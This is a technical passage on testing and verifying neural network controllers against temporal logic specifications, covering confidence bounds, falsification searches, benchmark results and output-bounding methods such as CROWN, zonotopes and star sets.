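Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's margin is the same whether half the runs succeed or all of them do, and it shrinks only with the square root of n. Using it to show a failure rate of at most one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion runs without a failure. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice for counting violations. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of numerical values, such as mean robustness, provided the values have known upper and lower limits.

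### The example controller

The example controller exceeds its limit from a strip of initial states about 0.000201 wide, so if initial states are drawn uniformly from [0, 1], about one run in 5,000 violates the specification.

The probability that 1,000 runs all satisfy the specification is 0.999799^1000, or about 0.82. Most engineers who tested this controller with 1,000 runs would therefore report an observed satisfaction rate of 100% and, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least 99.7%. That lower bound is correct, since the true rate is 99.98%, but the controller does not always satisfy the specification.

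A 95% chance of seeing at least one violation requires about 14,900 runs, since n must satisfy 0.999799^n ≤ 0.05. The chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs is still 13%.

These numbers don't depend on how many state variables the plant has. A test of 1,000 runs with no violations supports a satisfaction rate of at least 99.7% whether the plant has one state variable or a hundred. But extra state variables can shrink the probability of a violating region, as in the two-variable version of the spike.

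### Rates in published papers

Papers on training usually give a rate without an interval. For two of them, the published figures are enough to compute it.

| Controller | Satisfying runs | Rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serizawa and colleagues, single network | 160 of 200 | 80.0% | 73.8% to 85.3% |
| Serizawa and colleagues, one network per group of trajectories | 183 of 200 | 91.5% | 86.7% to 95.0% |
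| Hashemi and colleagues (2024), trained without noise | 654 of 1,000 | 65.4% | 62.4% to 68.3% |
| Hashemi and colleagues (2024), trained with noise | 944 of 1,000 | 94.4% | 92.8% to 95.7% |

In Serizawa and colleagues' 2025 experiment, each test case has a random initial state and two random obstacles. The intervals for the two satisfaction rates do not overlap, so the advantage of several networks over one is very unlikely to be due to the choice of test cases. The intervals account only for that random choice, so they do not show whether the advantage would remain after retraining both controllers.

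Hashemi and colleagues tested a point robot that has to visit two regions and avoid a third, with random disturbances at every step. Both controllers in the table were tested with the same level of noise, but only one was trained with it. The comparison shows why a report should include the distribution of disturbances, since testing the first controller without noise would have measured a different closed loop.

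Meng and Fan's results on six tasks are harder to interpret because they plot the satisfaction rates in a bar chart and mostly discuss differences between methods in the text. Excluding one search-based baseline, their controller beats the best alternative by 20% on tracking a river's centre line with a ship, 45% on robot navigation and 8% on moving a robot arm. On the three simpler tasks, it is about 3% behind the best alternative. For the traffic task, they also report a rate of 0.957 on validation states, but not how many states they used.

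The bars show "STL accuracy", the share of short segments that satisfy the formula, with one segment starting at each time step. Each ship task uses 20 test trajectories of 200 steps, which gives about 4,000 segments. But consecutive segments share nearly all their states, and a ship heading for an obstacle makes many of them fail at once. The segments are therefore not independent, so the binomial formula does not apply to them.

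If all 4,000 segments satisfied the formula, treating them as independent runs would give a lower bound of 0.9993. The valid bound for whole trajectories treats the 20 trajectories as the independent runs, which gives 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86. A segment rate also can't be converted into a trajectory rate. If 80 of the 4,000 segments fail, the failures may all come from one ship, leaving 95% of the trajectories without a failure, or they may be spread over all 20 ships, so that every trajectory contains at least one.

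Twenty runs also make it difficult to compare controllers. If one controller completed 16 of 20 trajectories and another completed 12, the intervals would be 56% to 94% and 36% to 81%, and chance alone could easily explain the difference of 20 percentage points.

The reinforcement learning paper *TGPO* (2025) samples 512 initial states for each of ten formulas per system and trains every controller from seven random seeds. If all 512 runs for one formula satisfied it, the 95% lower confidence bound on the satisfaction probability would be 0.994. However, the reported success rate is averaged over the formulas as well as the initial states. An average of 90% could mean that every formula holds in 90% of runs, or that nine always hold and one never does.

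The baselines in that paper also get ten attempts per initial state, and only the best counts, so their scores can overstate the reliability of a single run. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.3, the best of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because it favours the baselines over the paper's own method, which gets only one attempt. But a baseline's score isn't the satisfaction rate of a deployed controller, which can't discard a bad attempt.

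*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) measures the satisfaction rate over 100 episodes after every 5,000 training steps, which is a sensible way to track learning. The strongest claim that a perfect score on one of these tests supports is that the true satisfaction rate is at least 97%. If someone picked that score from many tests, the supported minimum is lower.

### Stopping when the result looks good

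Computing the bound after every run and stopping as soon as it is good enough can save simulation time. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) uses this approach to decide whether the satisfaction probability is above or below a chosen threshold p. The algorithm simulates a batch of runs, calculates the Clopper-Pearson error level for the answer the data currently support, and repeats until this level falls below a target of 1% or 5%.

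The tests covered three systems: a car climbing a hill, a two-legged walking robot and a magnet held in the air by a current. The walking robot's controller had two layers of 400 neurons, which the verification tools of the time could not handle. Most decisions took fewer than 200 runs on average, and the slowest took about 330 runs and 55 seconds. So few runs were enough because the thresholds were modest, such as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.999 would require at least 2,995 runs even if none failed.

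According to the text, the results table for the hill-climbing car shows whether the probability of reaching the top in time is greater than p. But for a 10-second limit, the table lists "false" for p = 0.3 and "true" for p = 0.9, which is impossible because any probability above 0.9 is also above 0.3. The entries make sense if they instead show whether the probability is below p. In that case, the car reaches the top within 10 seconds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, but the text gives a probability above 0.9.

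The table for the magnet fits the same reading. The walking robot's table fits only if its thresholds refer to the probability of violation. On that reading, the robot meets its safety conditions and walks 2.4 metres with a probability between 0.88 and 0.98. For 3 metres, the probability is between 0.80 and 0.88.

Stopping early also changes the error rate. Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the satisfaction probability exceeds 0.95, when it is exactly 0.95. After every run, they compute the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound, and they stop and make the claim once the bound exceeds 0.95. Because the claim is false, a valid method should lead to it at most 5% of the time.

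With no violations, the bound first exceeds 0.95 at run 59. If one violation has occurred, the engineer has to continue to run 93, with two to run 124, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to a stop gives the following:

| Violations so far | Run at which the engineer stops | Probability of a false claim by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 93 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 124 | 9.3% |
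| 3 | 153 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 181 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 208 | 12.6% |

The bound is valid at each of these run numbers if the engineer chose that number in advance. Repeated checking creates more opportunities for a good result to appear by chance, and by run 208 the probability of error is already two and a half times the stated level. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the observed rate will cross a boundary of this type again and again. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how widely random averages fluctuate. An engineer who kept running and checking indefinitely would eventually make the false claim with probability 1.

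The algorithm of Zarei and colleagues can also stop with the opposite answer, which limits the problem but does not remove it. They state that the answer is correct with probability at least 1 minus the target error whenever the true probability differs from p. When the true probability equals p, the algorithm still stops with probability 1, so it gives one of its two answers at least half the time. A tiny change in the true probability hardly changes how often each answer comes up. If the true probability is slightly to the side of p where the more frequent answer is wrong, the algorithm is therefore wrong nearly 50% of the time or more.

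Their experiments could not have revealed this because they repeated each decision 100 times and defined accuracy as agreement with the majority, without knowing the true answer. In one setting with a 5% error target, 92 of the 100 repetitions agreed. If the true error were 5%, eight or more disagreements would occur about 13% of the time, so this result alone is not evidence of a fault.

Several methods do allow an engineer to save runs without losing the guarantee:

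- Fix n in advance from the required precision. To estimate any probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Clopper-Pearson needs about 9,700 runs and Hoeffding 18,445.
- Use two stages. Budde and colleagues describe spending part of the permitted error on a rough first estimate, then calculating how many further runs the remaining error requires. This helps when the rate is close to 0 or 1, where fewer runs are enough.
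- Make each check stricter. Frey's method, which Budde and colleagues also discuss, calculates in advance how strict every check must be for the overall error to stay at 5%. The calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 runs.
- Use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value at the same time. The engineer can look after every run and stop for any reason.
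- Use the sequential probability ratio test. It requires an indifference region, a small range around p in which the engineer accepts either answer, and this avoids the difficulty with probabilities very close to p.

Kueffner and colleagues reviewed earlier work on systems with unknown transition probabilities and found that most of it made the error of reusing one confidence level for every check. Their own tool, which uses confidence sequences, needed on average one fiftieth as many samples as the previous best approach, so a valid method need not be slower. Part of that gain came from other improvements to the algorithm.

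### Bounding the robustness itself

A satisfaction rate depends only on whether each trajectory satisfies the specification. Two related methods keep the robustness values and produce statements such as "99% of trajectories have a robustness of at least 0.1".

Conformal prediction works by ranking. Take n independent trajectories from the fixed controller and sort their robustness values from lowest to highest, so that ρ₍₁₎ is the lowest and ρ₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th lowest. A new trajectory from the same distribution is equally likely to land in any position among them, which gives

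P(ρ_new ≥ ρ₍ᵣ₎) ≥ 1 − r/(n + 1)

With n = 999 and r = 10, there is a 99% probability that the robustness of the next trajectory is at least the tenth-lowest value. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

That 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 trajectories that the engineer might have drawn, so the coverage from any one set may be lower. To bound the coverage from the set actually drawn, Hashemi and colleagues use the fact that the probability covered by ρ₍ᵣ₎ follows a Beta(n + 1 − r, r) distribution across sets. In the example with 999 trajectories, the tenth-lowest value covers at least 98.4% of new trajectories with 95% confidence.

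The conformal prediction test uses 100,000 trajectories for each controller and r = 10, and checks that ρ₍₁₀₎ is positive. A positive value supports a satisfaction probability of at least 99.98% with 99.5% confidence. The test allows up to nine violations, and the Clopper-Pearson bound for nine violations in 100,000 runs gives exactly the same probability. When the threshold is zero, conformal prediction therefore gives no stronger guarantee than counting violations. Its advantage is that the engineer can report ρ₍₁₀₎, which shows how much margin nearly all trajectories have.

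The calculation by Hashemi and colleagues allows for violations of the specification from 0.02% of initial states, about the same share as in the example controller. This is a weaker result than their conclusion that the system "will not violate" the specification from unseen initial conditions.

The scenario approach comes from optimisation under uncertainty. A designer chooses d numbers so that a set of convex constraints holds for n random samples, and then asks how likely a new sample is to break a constraint. If V is that probability, then for any ε

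P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. To bound robustness, the designer chooses a single number, the largest γ that the robustness of all n sampled trajectories meets or exceeds. This is the lowest sampled value. With d = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^n, as in the zero-failure calculation. After 1,000 runs, the designer can state with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of trajectories have robustness no lower than the sample minimum.

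The formula cannot be applied to the training set with d as the number of network weights, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and the theorem does not cover it. Even if the theorem did apply, the result would be useless for the controllers of Meng and Fan, which have more than 130,000 weights and training sets of 50,000 states. The designer should first fix the network and then choose only γ, using new runs.

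Neither method limits how low the robustness of the remaining trajectories can be. If the lowest robustness in 1,000 runs of the example controller is 0.15, both methods give the correct result that at least 99.7% of initial states have a robustness of at least 0.15, but the worst initial state has a robustness of −0.1005.

### When a correct interval misleads

All of these bounds assume that future runs come from the tested distribution, so an interval computed from the original test can't show how a controller will perform when conditions change. Meng and Fan tested such a change in the ship-tracking task by moving the first obstacle away from the centre line and making the second one larger than in training. Without its backup policy, the controller satisfied the formula in 54% of segments, and only 6% of runs were safe. The backup policy raised these figures to 85% and 100%.

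If the new distribution gives no region more than c times its old probability, the probability of violation grows by at most a factor of c. For the example controller, switching from a uniform distribution on [0, 1] to one on [0.59, 0.61] makes the density in that interval 50 times higher, and the violation probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.01. A bound of 0.0002 on the original distribution is of little use unless the engineer can also say how much the real conditions may differ from it.

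Another common problem is using the same test runs to choose a controller and to estimate its satisfaction rate. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions of a controller during training, tests each on 100 new runs and keeps the one with the best score. If every version has a true satisfaction probability of 0.95, there is a 92% chance that at least one scores 98 or more. A one-sided 95% lower bound computed from the winning score would exceed the true probability in about 53% of such projects, instead of at most 5%.

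The simplest remedy is to choose a version and then test it on runs that were not used to choose it. Alternatively, the designer can divide the permitted error by the number of versions. With 20 versions, each bound then uses an error of 0.25%, and a perfect score on 100 runs supports a satisfaction rate of at least 94.2% instead of 97.0%. The same rule applies to less visible selection, such as changing the threshold γ after a disappointing test and retesting on the same states.

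A satisfaction rate also gives every violation the same weight. Serizawa and colleagues list four test cases in which the single network failed, with robustness values between −0.589 and −1.684. Each counts as one failure, although the worst misses the specification by almost three times as much as the mildest. They attribute failures of the single network to long detours that prevent the vehicle from reaching the goal in time, but a collision would have lowered the rate by the same amount.

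To show which requirements fail and how badly, engineers can report a separate rate for each part of the specification, such as avoiding obstacles and meeting the deadline, along with the lowest robustness in the test. Robustness can be used to compare severity only within one requirement, because a shortfall of 0.5 may mean half a metre in one predicate and half a metre per second in another.

Severity matters most for rare failures. Suppose one controller slightly misses its deadline in 1% of runs, another crashes in 0.01% of runs, and a crash does 1,000 times as much harm as a missed deadline. The second controller has the higher satisfaction rate, 99.99% against 99%, but its expected harm per run is ten times as high. In about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 runs each, it would not crash at all.

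## Searching for a violation

Falsification is a directed search for a trajectory that violates the specification. A statistical test draws its runs independently, whereas a falsification program uses the robustness of earlier runs to choose the next one. It tries to solve

minimise ρ(trajectory from x(0) under w), over all initial states x(0) and disturbances w that the model allows

and stops when it finds a negative value. One confirmed violation refutes the universal claim, and the designer can replay it to see what went wrong. A failed search leaves the answer "unknown". It doesn't even support a satisfaction rate, because the bounds in the previous section need independent runs from a fixed distribution.

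### One search, step by step

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe the falsification category of the same competition that compares verifiers for neural control systems. One of the methods, ConBO-LS, starts with random samples and continues with Bayesian optimisation. For a single requirement, a search of this type works as follows:

1. Describe each run by a finite list of numbers. Each uncertain coordinate of the initial state adds one number. A disturbance varies over time, so the engineer divides the horizon into segments and keeps the disturbance constant within each. Four initial coordinates and five segments give nine numbers.
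2. Sample 100 such lists at random, simulate each run and compute its robustness.
3. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested runs and the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Choose the next run where a low value is plausible, because the prediction is low or the uncertainty is large. A common rule maximises the expected improvement, the average of max(0, ρ_min − ρ) under the surrogate's predictions, where ρ_min is the lowest robustness so far.
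5. Simulate that run, add the result to the data and return to step 3. Stop at a negative robustness or after 1,500 simulations.

The first step limits what the search can find. If a violation needs a disturbance that changes faster than the segments allow, optimisation cannot find it.

Other methods replace the surrogate with local descent, starting from the sample with the lowest robustness and taking small steps that reduce it further. In the example controller, the spike covers initial states from 0.600 to 0.602, but only a strip about 0.0002 wide exceeds the limit of 1.2. Robustness within the spike falls towards x = 0.601 from both sides, so descent from almost anywhere in it leads to a violation. The lowest robustness outside the spike is 0.169, at x = 1. Samples in the middle 0.0016 of the spike have lower robustness than this, so the search would start from one of them. With 1,000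 uniform samples, the chance that at least one lands in this middle region is about 80%, compared with 18% for the violating strip itself.

Robustness can also be a poor guide for a search when a specification mixes units. For example, the robustness of the requirement "speed below 100 mph or engine speed below 4,300 rpm" is the larger of the two margins. At 90 mph and 3,800 rpm the margins are 10 and 500, so the robustness is 500, which gives no information about the vehicle's speed. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids it by choosing one part of the formula at a time and minimising the robustness of that part alone.

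### S-TaLiRo, Breach and their successors

S-TaLiRo and Breach are the two established falsification tools. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presents a Matlab toolbox that searches for trajectories of minimal robustness in models built with Simulink, a widely used simulation program. Its Python successor, *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues), lets users exchange both the optimiser and the program that computes robustness. Two of the eight tools in the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, use the original S-TaLiRo as a component. ARIsTEO, which is for models that take hours to simulate, searches a fast approximation of the model and then checks any violation on the original model.

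Verimag, a French research laboratory, describes Breach as a Matlab toolbox that checks STL requirements on recorded data, runs large sets of simulations and falsifies requirements using any of several optimisers. ForeSee builds on Breach, and FlexiFal, another competitor, uses Breach to compute robustness. Neither S-TaLiRo nor Breach entered the 2026 competition under its own name.

One of the competition's benchmarks has a neural network controller that moves a levitating magnet to a reference position. After the reference changes, the magnet must settle close to it within 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. In the version with a fixed input format, the search chooses only three numbers, the reference positions in three successive periods. The table gives results for two values of the tolerance parameter β. The larger value allows larger errors, so violations are rarer. Each method had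 ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations.

| Method | β = 0.03: successful attempts | Mean simulations | β = 0.04: successful attempts | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 10 | 277 | 4 | 358 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 127 | 5 | 809 |
| Python S-TaLiRo with ConBO-LS | 10 | 76 | 0 | none |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 158 | 10 | 170 |

The means include only successful attempts. GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a large language model, to propose inputs from the requirement and earlier results. ConBO-LS was the fastest method in the table for the tighter tolerance, but it found no violation of the looser one in ten attempts, while GLLMPro found one every time. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it divides its 1,500 simulations among all requirements for the same model. Still, an engineer who had used only ConBO-LS could easily have concluded that the controller met the looser tolerance.

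Random sampling found four violations in about 10,400 simulations, which suggests that the controller satisfies the looser requirement for about 99.96% of uniformly chosen inputs. Guided search can be slower than random sampling. When participants could choose the format of the input signal, random sampling needed 39 simulations on average to find a violation at the tighter tolerance, and ConBO-LS needed 367.

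Some search methods also estimate the share of the search space that violates the requirement. Part-X, another optimiser for the Python version of S-TaLiRo, divides the space into regions and fits a local surrogate in each. For one requirement on a line of five cars, it found a violation in nine of ten attempts, yet the reported lower and upper 95% bounds on the violating share were both 0. These bounds depend on how well the surrogates fit, so an upper bound of 0 doesn't prove that there are no violations.

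### Confirming a counterexample

A simulator's approximations can produce a false violation. Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = −5x, starting at x = 1, and the specification requires that x never be negative. The exact solution, exp(−5t), is always positive. Euler's method approximates the solution with a straight line over each time step, so a single step of 0.3 gives x = 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5, which violates the specification.

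A validated simulation accounts for integration and rounding errors by computing a small set that must contain the exact trajectory. If the whole set violates the requirement at some time, the model's exact trajectory does too. This is usually far easier than verifying the controller, because the simulation starts from a single point instead of the whole initial set. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool JuliaReach, like CORA, confirms its counterexamples this way.

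Mistakes can also arise when engineers transfer a counterexample between programs. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) describes the first edition of the falsification category in which all submitted inputs were independently checked. The checks uncovered several problems. In 2026 the validator rejected some inputs for an engine model because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, when the rules required a lower value. The original values were slightly below 61.2, but exporting them to a text file had rounded them up. The validator also did not confirm some violations from FalCAuN, a tool that ignores part of the behaviour between sampled time points.

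### Two violations at corners

In the category for neural control systems, three tools showed that two of the controllers violate their specifications. JuliaReach found both violations by starting from the corner of the initial set where every coordinate has its highest value.

The first controller balances a double pendulum, two connected links that should stand upright. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3, and all four must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Starting from (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), which CROWN-Reach also used, the closed loop violates this requirement within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. The benchmark calls this controller "more robust", but the "less robust" one has a different specification with wider limits, so the results don't show which of the two is more robust.

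The second controller flies a simple model of an airplane. Three velocity components and three angles each start between 0 and 1, and the other six state variables start at zero. For 2 seconds, the angles and the sideways position must stay between −1 and 1. When the velocity components and angles all start at 1, the sideways position leaves this range within 0.7 seconds.

Uniform sampling rarely tests starting points where every uncertain coordinate is near its limit. With d uncertain coordinates, the share of samples in the top tenth of every range is 0.1^d. The box of possible starting points has 2^d corners, which in many benchmarks is few enough to test them all.

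| Uncertain coordinates | Share of samples near the highest corner | Number of corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 64 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 4,096 |

Testing the corners first is therefore sensible, but the violations may extend well beyond them. CORA, which usually starts with random simulations, also refuted both controllers. For the airplane, the equations of motion give an initial sideways speed of 1.27 at the highest corner but 1.70 if the roll angle is 0 instead of 1, so that corner isn't the fastest start.

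The worst starting point is certain to be a corner only under special conditions, such as when robustness only rises or only falls along each coordinate. The example controller does not meet this condition, since robustness is 0.2 at the corner x = 0 and 0.169 at the corner x = 1, but all the violations are between them.

### A violation that robustness does not reveal

Suppose a search finds the violation near x = 0.601 in the example controller, and the designer repairs it by limiting the command so that the next state is never above 1.1. No trajectory can now exceed the limit of 1.2, but the controller still violates its specification.

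The remaining problem is a resting point, a state at which the command is zero. Between x = 0.600 and the point where the new cap takes effect, the next state is 1000.5x − 600, which equals x at x = 600/999.5, or about 0.6003. A trajectory that starts exactly there never moves, so it never falls to 0.2, and its robustness is −0.4003. A second resting point lies near 0.6017, on the other side of the spike. The original controller has the same two resting points, so its worst robustness is about −0.40 rather than the −0.1005 at the top of the spike.

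Both resting points are unstable. Any small distance from them grows about a thousandfold at each step, so most trajectories that start nearby leave quickly and reach 0.2 in time. To miss the deadline at step 5, a trajectory must be in the spike at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then jump above 0.8 at step 3. The states that cause this jump at step 2 fill a width of about 0.001. Going back one step divides the width by 1,000 but doubles the number of intervals, because the spike has two sides. The violating initial states therefore have a total width of

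0.001 × (2/1000)² = 0.000000004

or 4 billionths of the initial set. Uniform sampling would need about 750 million runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

Robustness does not guide the search to the resting point. Around x = 0.6003, it falls steadily towards x = 0.6008, where the cap takes effect, so descent passes over the resting point. Robustness drops below 0.1, its minimum over the rest of the initial set, only within about two millionths of a resting point. A surrogate fitted to ordinary samples would predict about 0.16 at 0.6003, which gives little reason to sample more closely there.

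Ordinary simulation can also miss this kind of violation because of rounding errors. Errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ grow a thousandfold per step too, so a simulated trajectory normally leaves the resting point after five or six steps. If the deadline were step 20, the simulated trajectory would normally satisfy the specification, although the exact trajectory never reaches 0.2.

### Searching during training

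A designer can also run the search while training the controller. In work first published in 2019, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2020), in *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers*, state the training problem as

maximise over the weights [ minimise over the initial states ρ ]

The inner minimisation is a falsification problem of finding the worst initial state for the current weights. The outer maximisation changes the weights to raise the lowest robustness. Yaghoubi and Fainekos solve it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for constrained optimisation.

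This design avoids diluting rare violations in an average loss. The search can also move to initial states outside a fixed sample, unlike a method that takes the lowest value over that sample. However, a weight change that helps one initial state can harm another, so the search has to continue throughout training.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on models of a vehicle and a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors. They report that it cut training time by more than 50% compared with their baseline. This speedup doesn't prove that the controller always meets its specification. If the inner minimum were exact and positive, the trained controller would satisfy the universal claim, but a falsification program can miss the worst state. With the capped example controller, the program would probably report a minimum of 0.1, and training would stop. Retraining on stored counterexamples,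 a related repair method, has the same weakness.

### Using proofs to narrow the search

Search and proof can divide the work. A program first proves that large parts of the search space contain no violation, then searches only the rest. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, apply this idea to controllers written as ordinary program code, and use a neural network to model the plant. If the code has k branches and runs H times, it can follow up to k^H different sequences of branches. RampoNN handles them in four steps:

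1. Compute the range of commands that each branch can produce.
2. For the start of each sequence, compute a set that contains all reachable states, and from it a lower and an upper bound on robustness.
3. If the lower bound is positive, discard every continuation, because all of them satisfy the specification. If the upper bound is negative, record the sequence as unsafe. Otherwise, extend it by one more branch and repeat.
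4. Use S-TaLiRo to search the full-length sequences that are still undecided.

The method depends on tight bounds, since loose ones leave nearly every sequence undecided. RampoNN therefore uses networks with polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU units. For networks of five layers with 2,048 neurons each, trained on an automotive engine, the computed set had about 20 times the volume found by sampling. With ReLU units it had about 18,700 times the volume. (Tsujio and colleagues write that the first set is only 19% larger, but the volumes in their table show that it is 1,900% larger.)

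RampoNN was tested on a water tank and an engine, with up to ten control steps and a three-hour time limit. S-TaLiRo alone timed out without finding the violations that need long sequences of branches. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks could rule out almost nothing and also timed out. The full method found the most violations and reduced analysis time by up to 98.27%.

A second experiment used RampoNN to debug the engine controller. It found a violation in the first version after 40 seconds and another in the repaired version after 64 seconds. For the third version, it ran for 17 minutes and found none. The sequences it discarded are proved safe, provided the assumed error bound for the plant model is correct, but for the undecided ones the only evidence of safety is that the search found no violation.

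The same division of work could find the resting-point violation in the capped example controller. The program first splits the initial set into 1,000 equal intervals. In 998 of them the state halves at every step, so they are easy to prove safe. The program then keeps splitting the other two in half and discards every piece it can prove safe. With tight bounds, only a handful of pieces remain at each stage, and they close in on the resting points. After about 20 halvings they are less than a billionth wide, and a simulation from the middle of each piece would find a violation. For a real controller, the program needs reliable bounds on the network's outputs over a whole set of states.

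## Bounding the network's output over a set of states

Every proof about a neural network controller requires the verifier to find a set that contains every command the network can produce from a box of states. A box is a range for each state variable. The set can be larger than necessary, but if it leaves out a possible command, the proof may miss a violation.

A network alternates between linear layers, which are easy to bound, and activation functions, which are not. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit r(z) = max(0, z) lies between l and h for all states in the box. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and outputs z. If h ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. If l < 0 < h, the unit is undecided, because some states in the box may turn it on and others off. Verification methods differ mainly in how they treat undecided units.

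### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. A ReLU unit turns the interval [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)]. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

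The example controller adds this spike term to the command −0.5x:

1000·[r(x − 0.600) − 2r(x − 0.601) + r(x − 0.602)]

Over [0, 1], the three units lie in [0, 0.4], [0, 0.399] and [0, 0.398]. The bracket is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.398 = 0.798 and at least −2 × 0.399 = −0.798, which puts the spike term between −798 and 798, although its true range is 0 to 1. The upper bound is loose because it combines the values of the first and third units at x = 1 with the value of the second unit at x ≤ 0.601, and x cannot be in both places at once.

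Using smaller boxes tightens the bounds only slowly. Above 0.602 the spike term is exactly zero, but on a box of width w its interval bounds are still ±2000w, because they are computed as if the three units varied independently.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants. For an undecided unit, the bounds are

αz ≤ r(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),  with any α from 0 to 1

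The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (h, h), and the curve never rises above it. The lower line passes through the origin. A method called CROWN uses these lines as follows:

1. Find l and h for every unit, working forward through the layers.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
3. To get an upper bound, replace each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line.
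4. Repeat for the layer before, until the bound is a linear function of the state.
5. Maximise this function over the box. The maximum is at a corner, so this takes one comparison per state variable.

Above 0.602, all three units of the example controller are on, so the linear bounds on each unit are exact. The bracket becomes (x − 0.600) − 2(x − 0.601) + (x − 0.602), which is zero for every x. Linear bounds can therefore prove that the bracket is zero on a box of any width in this region, while interval bounds can't prove it on any box there.

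Over [0, 1], all three units are undecided, and the upper bound on the bracket is 0.4x + 0.398x − 2α(x − 0.601). With α = 0, its maximum is 0.798, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.399, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.4796, so the spike term is at most 479.6. The best lower bound on the spike term is −478.8. The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses α for each unit by gradient ascent. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also supports other activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid.

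### Zonotopes and star sets

Instead of bounding one output at a time, a program can push a whole set of states forward through the network. A zonotope is a set of the form

c + ε₁g₁ + ... + εₘgₘ,  with each ε between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g describe the directions in which the set extends. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another one. For an undecided unit, the usual method encloses the ReLU curve between two parallel lines with slope λ = h/(h − l):

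λz ≤ r(z) ≤ λ(z − l)

and adds a new ε for the position between them. The lower line is negative for z < 0, so the set includes negative outputs that a ReLU can never produce. For the spike term over [0, 1], zonotopes give ±479.6. Above 0.602 they give exactly zero, because the same ε represents x in all three units.

A star set has the same form, but any system of linear inequalities can limit the coefficients, so it can treat undecided units more tightly. The program adds a variable y for the unit's output, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l). These describe a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU curve between l and h. But every bound now requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

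Star sets also have an exact version. At each undecided unit, the program splits the star in two, one part with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The unit is linear on each part, so the result stays exact, but n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ stars. The example controller's three units have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but only four occur between 0 and 1. Hashemi and colleagues rely on this exact version for their sound and complete results.

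### Satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers

Exact methods can also hand the on/off choices to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets an output y and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ hδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the same triangle as the star set. Solvers use this relaxed problem to rule out many combinations of δ values without trying each one.

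Satisfiability solvers search directly over the on/off patterns. When NeuralSAT, one such solver, finds that a pattern can't lead to a violation, it identifies the on/off choices that rule a violation out and skips every other pattern that contains them.

All these methods are sound if the computer's arithmetic is exact. The table compares them for ReLU networks.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Complete | Spike term over [0, 1] |
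|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | the range of each unit | all relations between units | no | −798 to 798 |
| Linear relaxation | linear bounds on the output in terms of the state | the kink of each undecided unit | no | −478.8 to 479.6 |
| Zonotopes | linear relations between units | the kink, and the fact that outputs are never negative | no | −479.6 to 479.6 |
| Star sets with triangles | linear relations and all three sides of the triangle | the kink | no | −478.8 to 479.6 |
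| Exact star sets and solvers | everything | nothing, but the time can grow exponentially | yes | 0 to 1 |

### Branch-and-bound

A range of −479 to 480 is useless for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. But bounds tighten as the box shrinks, so a program can split the box wherever they are too loose. This is called branch-and-bound:

1. Compute bounds for the box. If they prove the claim, discard the box.
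2. Otherwise, run the network on a few states in the box. If one of them violates the claim, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the box and repeat for each part.

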